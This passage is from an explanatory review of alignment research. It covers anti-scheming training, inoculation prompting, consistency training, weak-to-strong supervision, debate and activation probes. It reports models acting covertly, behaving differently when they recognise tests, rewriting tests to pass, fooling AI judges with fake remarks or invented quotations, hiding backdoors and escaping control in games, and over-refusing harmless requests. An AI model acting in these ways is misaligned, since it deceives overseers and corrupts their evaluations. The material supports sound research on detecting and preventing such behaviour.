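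The researchers tested the models on tasks far from the training data. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, o3's rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%, and o4-mini's fell from 8.7% to 0.3%. This is strong evidence that the training transfers to new tasks, but much weaker evidence that it would work on other models, since both came from one developer. OpenAI keeps their weights private, so an outside team could repeat the training only on a different model. o3 also still acted covertly in one test in 250, though the researchers designed these tests to provoke misbehaviour.

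Schoen and colleagues also started from a model that earlier training had given a hidden goal. The anti-scheming training largely stopped the model from pursuing that goal, but further attempts to provoke it still turned up misbehaviour. This is a more demanding test than most alignment techniques face, because a model that is already scheming is the kind the training is meant to fix and also has a reason to fake the result.

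The main difficulty is that the models often recognised the tests and said so in their reasoning. The researchers edited this reasoning and showed that it affected behaviour. The model acted covertly less often when the edited reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more often when they removed such remarks. The anti-scheming training also made these remarks more common.

A made-up example shows how far this could distort the result. Suppose a model acts covertly in 20% of situations that it takes to be real and in 1% of those that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 40% of the tests, its measured rate is 12.4%. If training raises recognition to 95% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to about 2%, even though the model is just as covert in real use. Schoen and colleagues conclude only that awareness may explain part of the reduction. With Opus 4.5, by contrast, Anthropic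 saw awareness and misbehaviour fall together.

The researchers could do this analysis only because o3 wrote its reasoning in more or less readable English. They warn that the method will become less reliable as models' reasoning departs from ordinary language, and Pachocki's account of OpenAI's newer models suggests that this decline has already begun.

### Teaching good behaviour during pretraining

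All of these methods start with a model already trained on a great deal of text about AI. Much of that text, from science fiction to safety research, describes machines that deceive people or seize power, and a model asked to act as an AI assistant may draw on it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most material about AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other) when the stakes were high. The documents included news articles, research papers and stories, and gave the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative.

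The training objective was the usual one of predicting the next token. To measure the effect, the researchers wrote scenarios in which the model has to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered some of these scenarios, and the researchers held the rest back. Before any post-training, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

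| Pretraining text | Scenarios the documents covered | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the documents about misaligned AI only moved the model from slightly below chance to chance, and they had no effect on the held-out scenarios. The evidence that such documents make models misaligned is therefore fairly weak, and much weaker than the evidence that documents about aligned AI improve alignment. Adding documents about aligned AI also worked better than removing all the text about AI, and it is easier for a developer than filtering an entire training set.

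The effect persisted through some later training. All four models then received the same post-training on about two million example conversations, followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary pretraining. Oddly, the model trained on text about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

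Developers can use the technique without retraining a model from scratch. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training produced a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout. A full training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, so avoiding a new one saves a lot of computing time.

Tice and colleagues describe the safety tax as minimal, with average scores on seven capability tests falling by two to four percentage points. Some individual scores fell further. The model that read the documents throughout lost 11 points each on a test of everyday physical reasoning and a set of easy science questions. Adding the documents at the very end avoided most of those losses but lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by six points. The researchers did only one run of each kind, so they can't say how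 much of these changes is noise.

The held-out scenarios were new, but they came from the same generator, Claude Opus 4.5, and asked for the same kind of choice between two options. A model might pick the right option and still act badly over a long task, which these models were too weak to attempt. The post-training also included no reinforcement learning on hard objectives, which Pachocki expects to distort good habits from pretraining. The documents didn't help when the researchers tried them as a defence against emergent misalignment.

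### Asking for the behaviour you don't want

One of the main aims of inoculation prompting is to prevent emergent misalignment. A developer may have training data that teaches something useful along with something harmful, such as code that passes its tests by cheating. The developer leaves the data as it is, adds an instruction that asks for the harmful part, and trains the model on both. The developer then drops the instruction when people use the model.

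Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a harmless example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on school maths problems with the answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then tended to answer unrelated questions in Spanish capitals too. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

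They think it works because the instruction makes the training data less surprising. Fine-tuning penalises a model by −log of the probability it gave to the training answer. Suppose the model would normally give a Spanish answer a probability of 0.001, but gives it 0.9 when told to speak Spanish. The penalty is 6.9 without the instruction and 0.1 with it. Training therefore changes the model very little when the instruction is present, whereas without it, training has to make the model speak Spanish by default.

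The same technique worked on more serious traits. The sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" sharply reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each. One dataset contained insecure code, another reward hacking, and the third only eccentric tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Tan and colleagues repeated the result on a smaller GPT-4.1 model and on one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

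A second team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), found the technique at about the same time and gave its paper the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They worked with small open models, including members of the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mixtral families. In one experiment, they trained a Qwen model on coding solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the expected answer. After training with two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model solved more problems properly than before. Presumably it still learned from the cheating examples how to follow instructions and write valid code.

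The method has transferred across tasks and model families, but small changes in wording can break it. In an experiment on sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), Wichers and colleagues got good results from the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct." Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. They recommend trying several prompts on the untrained model and choosing the one that most strongly brings out the bad behaviour. In four experiments, how strongly a prompt did this correlated with how well it later worked, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In a fifth, none of the prompts brought out any cheating, so researchers could not use this test to choose between them, although some later worked well.

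*Inoculation Adapters* (June 2026) reports a similar problem, in which prompts often failed to bring out either harmful advice or emergent misalignment, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings before settling on "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor." If refusals are the cause, the technique may become harder to apply as the starting model becomes better behaved.

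In an independent test, *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also used reinforcement learning, whereas both original papers used only supervised fine-tuning. The model must combine a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test that checks it. The model can edit both files, so it can either solve the problem or rewrite the test to accept any answer. The researchers can always tell which it did by checking the arithmetic.

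The researchers first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which happened to cheat. They then rewarded the models for passing the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but after this fine-tuning their cheating peaked at 80–90% of problems. Llama-3.1-8B, trained the same way, hardly cheated, so even the problem that inoculation is meant to solve does not arise reliably across model families.

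For the inoculated runs, the researchers included a sentence about the loophole in the training prompt. Both Qwen models then cheated nearly 100% of the time, but almost completely stopped when the researchers removed the sentence.

Khalifa and colleagues take this to mean that the cheating depends on the prompt and is not deeply ingrained. Inoculation is supposed to achieve this, but the result also means that the models never became unwilling to cheat. They learned to cheat when told about the loophole. The sentence works rather like a backdoor, a trigger that switches on behaviour a model does not otherwise show. A coding agent reads a lot of text that its developer did not write, and some of it may mention a loophole. The experiment compared the full sentence with no sentence, so the effect of a partial reminder is unknown. Tan and colleagues found that prompts absent from training could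 bring inoculated traits back fairly easily. In one case, a system prompt about the security of the model's code brought back broad misalignment.

Inoculation also did worse than simpler fixes in this test. With inoculation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of correct solutions dropped early in training and only partly recovered. When the researchers deleted the cheating examples before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of problems, the best result of any method they tried. Penalising detected cheating also preserved performance. But filtering requires a reliable check on every training example, and a penalty requires a detector that runs throughout training. Inoculation requires only a description of the cheat, so it is most useful for misbehaviour that developers can describe but cannot reliably detect.

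A related technique deliberately uses the dependence on prompts. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tell the model during training how easily its evaluator can be swayed, then tell it in use that the evaluator is strict. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge users' answers to simple sums, with rewards that partly depended on its agreeing with the user. The model accepted 48% of wrong answers with ordinary training and 22% with their method. But the 22% is an average over nine runs that differed only in their random seed. Six runs learned to respond to the description of the evaluator, while three stayed sycophantic for no visible reason, so others cannot yet apply the method with predictable results.

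In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant. When asked for unbiased writing, the model produced even-handed text 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained without the labels. The rate was 82% before any training on slanted articles, so the labels prevented only about half of the decline.

### Training a model to agree with itself

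Inoculation makes a behaviour depend on a piece of text, whereas consistency training tries to remove such a dependence. Models often answer a plain question correctly but get it wrong when the user hints at a preferred answer. They also often refuse a harmful request when it is made plainly but comply when it is put inside a role-play. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's good behaviour on the plain prompts to correct its behaviour on the altered ones.

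They tried two versions. In bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT, an earlier method that they adopted, the model answers a clean prompt such as "What is 2 + 2?" The researchers then fine-tune it to give the same answer to a wrapped prompt, in which the user says they like the answer 5. Activation consistency training, or ACT, works on the model's internal numerical states instead. It minimises the average, over the model's layers and the tokens at the end that both prompts share, of

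‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

where h(wrapped) is the internal state of the model in training as it reads the wrapped prompt, and h₀(clean) is the state of the original model as it reads the clean one. If the two match, the hint has had no effect on the shared text.

The researchers tested BCT and ACT on four of Google's open Gemma models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model. Both methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts on questions from a test not used in training, without harming general knowledge. BCT was much more effective against jailbreaks. On one set of harmful requests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. But it also led to more refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous. On average across two tests of each kind, the BCT model complied with 5.7% of jailbreaks and answered 75.5% of the harmless requests,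 while the ACT model complied with 38.1% and answered 88.3%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would fix much of this problem, but they did not try it.

One advantage of consistency training as a candidate for a general method is that it needs no fixed set of model answers. A developer that changes its rules or moves to a new model can generate fresh answers from its current model. Training on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo gave worse results on the sycophancy task, though answers from a more recent model caused no consistent problem on the jailbreak task. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) reports that researchers have since applied consistency training to persona drift, in which a model slips out of its assigned character.

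The method assumes that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only the examples where it did, and they warned that the same training could make a model consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute. They took seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned copies to have one of four faults. Then they applied BCT, ACT and five other methods in which a model generates, selects or revises its own training answers. For BCT and ACT, the fault rate changed by these amounts, in percentage points, averaged over 20 runs on the smaller models:

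| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on a misleading cue in the data | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The results for misleading cues, and BCT's result for sycophancy, could be due to chance. But the overall pattern is the same when Africa and Mani combine the results from all the methods. Consistency training reduced emergent misalignment in 72% of runs and reward hacking in 63%, but sycophancy in only 25%.

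This seems to contradict the Google result that both methods reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani explain that Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, which mostly answered clean prompts well, whereas their own models were already so sycophantic that even their answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic. The explanation is plausible but a little puzzling, because the clean prompt in their example asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and gives the model no opinion to agree with. Another comparison supports the general point that the starting model matters. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama base models but made almost no difference in the post-trained versions.

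They also suggest that consistency training strengthens faults that look the same everywhere and weakens faults that vary. Their sycophantic models followed a rigid template of agreement and praise, while their reward-hacking models cheated in many different ways.

Africa and Mani prove that generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and less common if they are less likely to. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are sycophantic and it keeps the highest-scoring of three. If sycophantic answers always score higher, the model keeps an honest one only when all three are honest, so 78% of the kept answers are sycophantic (1 − 0.6³). If sycophantic answers always score lower, 6% of the kept answers are sycophantic (0.4³).

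The scores were only weakly related to the faults, so selection can't explain most of the changes. Retraining a model on its own first answers, with no selection, reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and barely changed sycophancy. Having the model revise its answers before retraining raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. Africa and Mani therefore think that retraining on the model's own output suppresses the brittle faults and that selecting or revising the answers makes sycophancy worse, but they say a full causal account is still missing.

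Scale may also change the direction of the effect. In single runs on 70-billion-parameter models, the methods that generate training answers eliminated emergent misalignment but increased reward hacking, which they had tended to reduce in smaller models. So few runs are only weak evidence, but a developer that tested the methods on a small model could get the opposite effect on a large one.

Africa and Mani recommend removing faults like sycophancy before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards. That works for faults the developer already knows about. They did not test scheming, but they expect it to be a coherent, goal-directed fault, the kind that consistency training would probably strengthen.

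## Supervising models that know more than their supervisors

Developers may also fail to recognise a fault they see. When a model knows more than its supervisors, they will sometimes approve a wrong answer or reject a right one, without knowing which of their judgements were mistaken.

Supervisors' systematic mistakes do more harm than random ones. If a tired supervisor mislabels one example in ten at random, a model trained on enough examples can still learn the right rule, because the mistakes have no pattern. But people's mistakes usually follow a pattern. If supervisors tend to accept any proof that is long and confidently written, a capable model can learn to write long, confident proofs even when they are wrong.

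Experiments on today's systems can only imitate the supervision of a model that knows more than its supervisor, because scoring the result requires correct answers that the experimenter could have used to train the model. Researchers therefore hide these answers from a weak supervisor and use them only to measure how well the training worked.

### Weak teachers and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's Superalignment team replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. They fine-tuned this teacher on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the difference that the student made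 up:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (fully supervised student − weak teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 70% and the fully supervised student 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that only matched its teacher would score 0, and one that matched the fully supervised student would score 1.

Burns and colleagues hoped for a PGR above 0 because the student had already learned a great deal in pretraining. A model that can write complicated code probably has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the labels only have to indicate which part of its knowledge the task requires. The PGR could still be 0, because training rewards the student for giving the teacher's answers, mistakes included.

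The researchers used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. The students almost always beat their teachers, but by very different margins:

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
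| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, and up to 0.4 or more when the gap was small | Training a series of models of increasing size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Training the student on the replies first, without the preferences |

The last row matters most for alignment because RLHF trains against a model that makes these predictions. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

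Each remedy helped mainly with one kind of task. The confidence method lets the student keep its own answer when it is confident and the teacher's label differs. It raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the weakest teacher and the strongest student, but slightly hurt smaller students. In the chess experiments, the researchers had the teacher train a slightly larger model, which then trained a larger one, and so on. This method is a small version of Garriga-Alonso's induction, in which each model aligns its successor. The method helped a lot with chess, a little with language questions and not at all with predicting preferences.

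Burns and colleagues offer two partial explanations for why the results varied so much. One is that students sometimes copy their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy at predicting preferences rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping at the peak would have raised the PGR by about 0.05 on preferences and about 0.15 on the language questions, but finding the peak requires the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

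The other explanation is that some knowledge is easier to bring out. The largest models could do many of the language tasks about as well with five examples in a prompt as after fine-tuning, so they had little left to learn from the weak labels. Neither explanation fully accounts for the gap between the language questions and the preference predictions, which Burns and colleagues list as an open question.

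The researchers also describe two ways their set-up may be too easy. A model pretrained on human writing is very good at predicting what people will say, so a superhuman model could easily learn to give the answer its human supervisor would give. The students in these experiments had no comparable practice at imitating small language models. The students may also have seen the answers, or something close to them, in pretraining, since people discuss simple science questions online, whereas nobody has written down what only a superhuman model knows. As a partial reply, the researchers used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to teach a newer vision model that had never seen a labelled image, and the student still did much better than its teacher.

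Later work has reported much higher scores, including a PGR of 0.97 from AI agents in an April 2026 study. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small network to predict from the teacher's internal states whether each label is correct, then discards the labels that are probably wrong. On tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained on the remaining labels matched and sometimes beat students trained on correct labels. This could be very useful when one AI supervises another, but developers can't read a human supervisor's internal states in the same way.

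### How a debate is supposed to work

Weak-to-strong supervision is meant to produce a good model despite bad labels, while debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to improve the labels. In a debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a weaker judge decides which is right. The winner gets the reward during training.

An accounting dispute shows why this might help. A judge has to decide the total of 1,024 invoices but has time to read only one. The honest debater says the total is £500,000, and the dishonest one says £600,000. The judge asks each of them for a subtotal for each half of the pile. Their totals differ, so they must disagree about at least one half. The judge chooses a half they disagree about and asks them to split it again. After ten splits they disagree about a single invoice, and the judge reads it. The honest debater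 only has to report true figures, because the dishonest one can't defend a false total without eventually lying about an invoice the judge can check.

In this example, honesty is the easier strategy because the opponent can always trace a lie to a point where the judge can see it. According to the summary in *The Oversight Game* (2025), the 2018 paper proved the much more general result that a judge limited to a modest amount of computation could use debate between perfect players to answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that the judge has to inspect very little of the transcript, even for complex problems.

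Most real arguments don't divide neatly into separate parts. A dishonest debater might build an argument with so many plausible steps that even an honest opponent can't find the false one, a problem known as obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses this problem with a different form of debate, in which one AI breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true.

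The UK AI Security Institute has been studying what else would have to be true for debate to guarantee anything. The alignment part of its research agenda grew out of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the sketch's argument requires debate to provide a reward that developers can trust, and a solution to obfuscated arguments. It also assumes convergence, meaning that training gets close to the best possible play, and exploration, meaning that the model tries good strategies during training, because reinforcement learning can't reward something a model never does.

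The sketch concludes that its argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly for borrowing the name from established safety engineering but little of the practice. Engineers in that field use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life, which alignment safety cases rarely cover.

### Debates with weaker judges

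Most early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) used questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used the same kind of question and trained the debaters against copies of themselves, which made the judge more accurate.

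These results may overstate debate's advantage. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the experimenters made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, and that many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant hid the relevant evidence. Debate's advantage also shrinks when the judge can read the text, which suggests that some of the advantage came from opponents quoting useful passages.

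*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions that combine text with images. When no text was hidden from the judge, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps. A strong model answered coding and logic problems and defended its own answers, so no model had to argue for something it believed was false. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. The researchers scored the judge with a measure that weights right and wrong answers equally. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairs and made no difference in the other two.

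In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. A developer could test for both conditions in advance, but only on problems with known answers. The link between these conditions and success is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs.

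Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers. In training, this mistake is more harmful than rejecting a good answer, because it teaches the model that flawed work is acceptable, while a mistaken rejection only withholds a reward. Almost all of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

### Training with a critic

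A judge that does well on a fixed set of debates may do much worse once models train to win its approval. Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

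In each round, the model solves a problem and shows its solution. The same model, prompted as a critic, then writes a short critique. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Training then updates the model in both roles but leaves the judge unchanged.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions included remarks written as if by the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge maintained about the same accuracy for much longer, and the solver stayed close to its best accuracy.

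Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, but their baseline was the model trained without a critic rather than the judge, so the figure is not comparable with those of Burns and colleagues. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The judge's accuracy was 66.7%. With the judge as the baseline, training recovered about 56% of the gap without a critic and 76% with one.

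The gain of two points is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the fact that accuracy stayed at its peak. A developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that stays accurate is much safer to use than one that the developer has to stop at the right moment.

The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but the limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. They think that without such restrictions, debate training would probably teach critics to hack the judge. Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time and found that their critic also exploited the judge, using spurious objections.

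One prompt told the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions, while another told it to make the strongest case against every solution. Both critics ended up attacking almost every solution because the reward encouraged it.

When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, the critic began to invent quotations. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge. Rebuttals did not help in the tests by Elasky and colleagues, but they may help when the judge is very weak and the critic is being trained to win.

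### People as judges

In these experiments one AI judged another, but developers want to know whether debate helps people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers designed the experiment so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Among those who questioned a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

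That is a real improvement, but the participants were choosing between two statements, so 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Combining several people's weighted votes gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

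AI judges did not benefit in the same way. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. These judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had fewer errors to correct. Even so, developers cannot assume that a debate protocol tested with human judges will also work with AI judges, or the reverse.

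Human judges also have weaknesses that a debater could learn to exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and decide who was guilty. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right.

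The researchers had kept only tricks that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the figure describes a deliberate attack rather than an ordinary debate. But training debaters to win also rewards whatever changes verdicts. If both debaters learned the same tricks, the effects might cancel out, but the experiment can't show whether they would because only one side used a trick at a time.

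*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that researchers have paid too little attention to the people who judge AI systems' work. It lists five bottlenecks in human supervision, including biased judgement, limited attention and the difficulty of checking work that requires expertise. Debate was designed mainly to help people check such work, but it could make biased judgement worse if it trains models to be persuasive.

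### How supervision weakens as the gap grows

None of these experiments shows how quickly supervision fails as the system gets further ahead of its supervisor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this by treating supervision as a game between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. They had many language models play both roles against one another and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. If the ratings are G and H, the chance that the Guard wins is

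P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. A Houdini 200 points ahead leaves it 24%, and one 400 points ahead leaves it 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game, which may rise quickly or slowly with general ability. Engels and colleagues therefore compared them with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots. They modeled skill at a game as flat until a system is capable enough to play, then rising in a straight line with general ability, then flat again once the system plays perfectly. Supervision gets harder with each generation if the Houdini's skill rises faster than the Guard's. For example, if 100 points of general ability add 50 points to a Houdini's skill and only 10 to a Guard's, even a supervisor one generation behind will eventually lose almost every game.

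They tested four games and estimated how often the Guard would win against a Houdini 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Guard's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 51.7% |
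| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 9.4% |

At this gap, the judge in debate contributed almost nothing, since 51.7% is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Debate's score is far higher than those of the other games, but a Guard that played at random in those games would almost never win. Within debate, more capable judges did better on three sets of questions but hardly better on a fourth.

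The estimates already allow for intermediate supervisors, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. This makes each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. If ten steps each work 99% of the time, at least one will fail about 10% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that adding steps often helps, but when a Houdini beats a Guard of equal general ability, a single step appears to be best. Garriga-Alonso's induction therefore needs small gaps between models, a form of supervision that favours the supervisor, and steps reliable enough that many can succeed in a row.

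There is little reason to trust the percentages as forecasts. The researchers told models to act as adversaries, which is much easier than finding a model that training made adversarial by accident. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because the backdoors were harder to spot. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although a mistake in one could easily cause a mistake in the next.

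### What a developer would still need

Burns and colleagues call their methods proofs of concept and don't recommend deploying them, and Kenton and colleagues call their results an early step. Neither team reports using its method to train a released model.

Adding a critic would be a fairly natural change for a developer that already uses an AI judge in post-training, but it slows training. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and they used about half of each batch to train the critic, so the solver took longer to reach its best accuracy.

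A more serious obstacle is that researchers had the correct answers while developing these methods. Burns and colleagues checked their results against correct labels many times while choosing between methods, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end. Kenton and colleagues tried several plausible alternatives, including showing the judge two solutions at once and using a critic that did not train alongside the solver, and could see that these did no better than training without a critic. On a task where nobody knows the answers, a developer would have to make the same choices without that check.

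The tasks that most need better supervision are also less clear-cut than maths. Kenton and colleagues give open-ended research and difficult value judgements as examples, and warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one in such tasks. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* raises the same concern, that models will become more compelling faster than they become more accurate on hard-to-verify questions.

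All of these studies measure whether a model or its judge gets the right answer, and most assume that the model is trying to win. Kenton and colleagues did instruct the solver to give wrong answers, but training soon overrode the instruction. An instruction in a prompt is also a mild form of misalignment, and they left models with learned misaligned behaviour to future work. A model like that might not try to win at all. Debate works only if the debaters really compete, and in this experiment the solver and the critic were the same model, which probably makes collusion easiest.

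## Turning probes and classifiers into deployed safeguards

Debate and weak-to-strong training are still experimental, but some safety techniques are now used in products. Google DeepMind runs activation probes in Gemini, and Anthropic guards Claude with both probes and classifiers. Both companies have published fairly detailed accounts of the work, including designs that failed.

These systems are meant to detect misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. Neither company built them to catch a model with misaligned goals. They are still useful evidence about alignment, because they show how much work it can take to turn a technique that succeeds in an experiment into one that a company can run on all its traffic.

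### How a probe reads a prompt

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called an activation. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the prompt has some property, such as asking for help with an attack. Developers want this extra check because training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't work reliably enough. A second language model could do the checking, but one as capable as the first may double the cost of the service. A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already produced.

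Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how they developed probes to spot cyberattack requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in a token's activation x by a learned weight and adds up the results, which gives the token a score, w·x. For a prompt of n tokens, the probe then averages the scores:

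f = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

It flags the prompt if sigmoid(f + b) is above a chosen threshold, where b is one more learned number.

Averaging a probe's token scores works on short prompts but fails on long ones. Suppose the 50 tokens of a harmful request score +8 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the mean is +3.5, which looks harmful. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the same request gives a mean of about −0.96, which looks harmless. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. The averaging probe missed 99% of long attack prompts.

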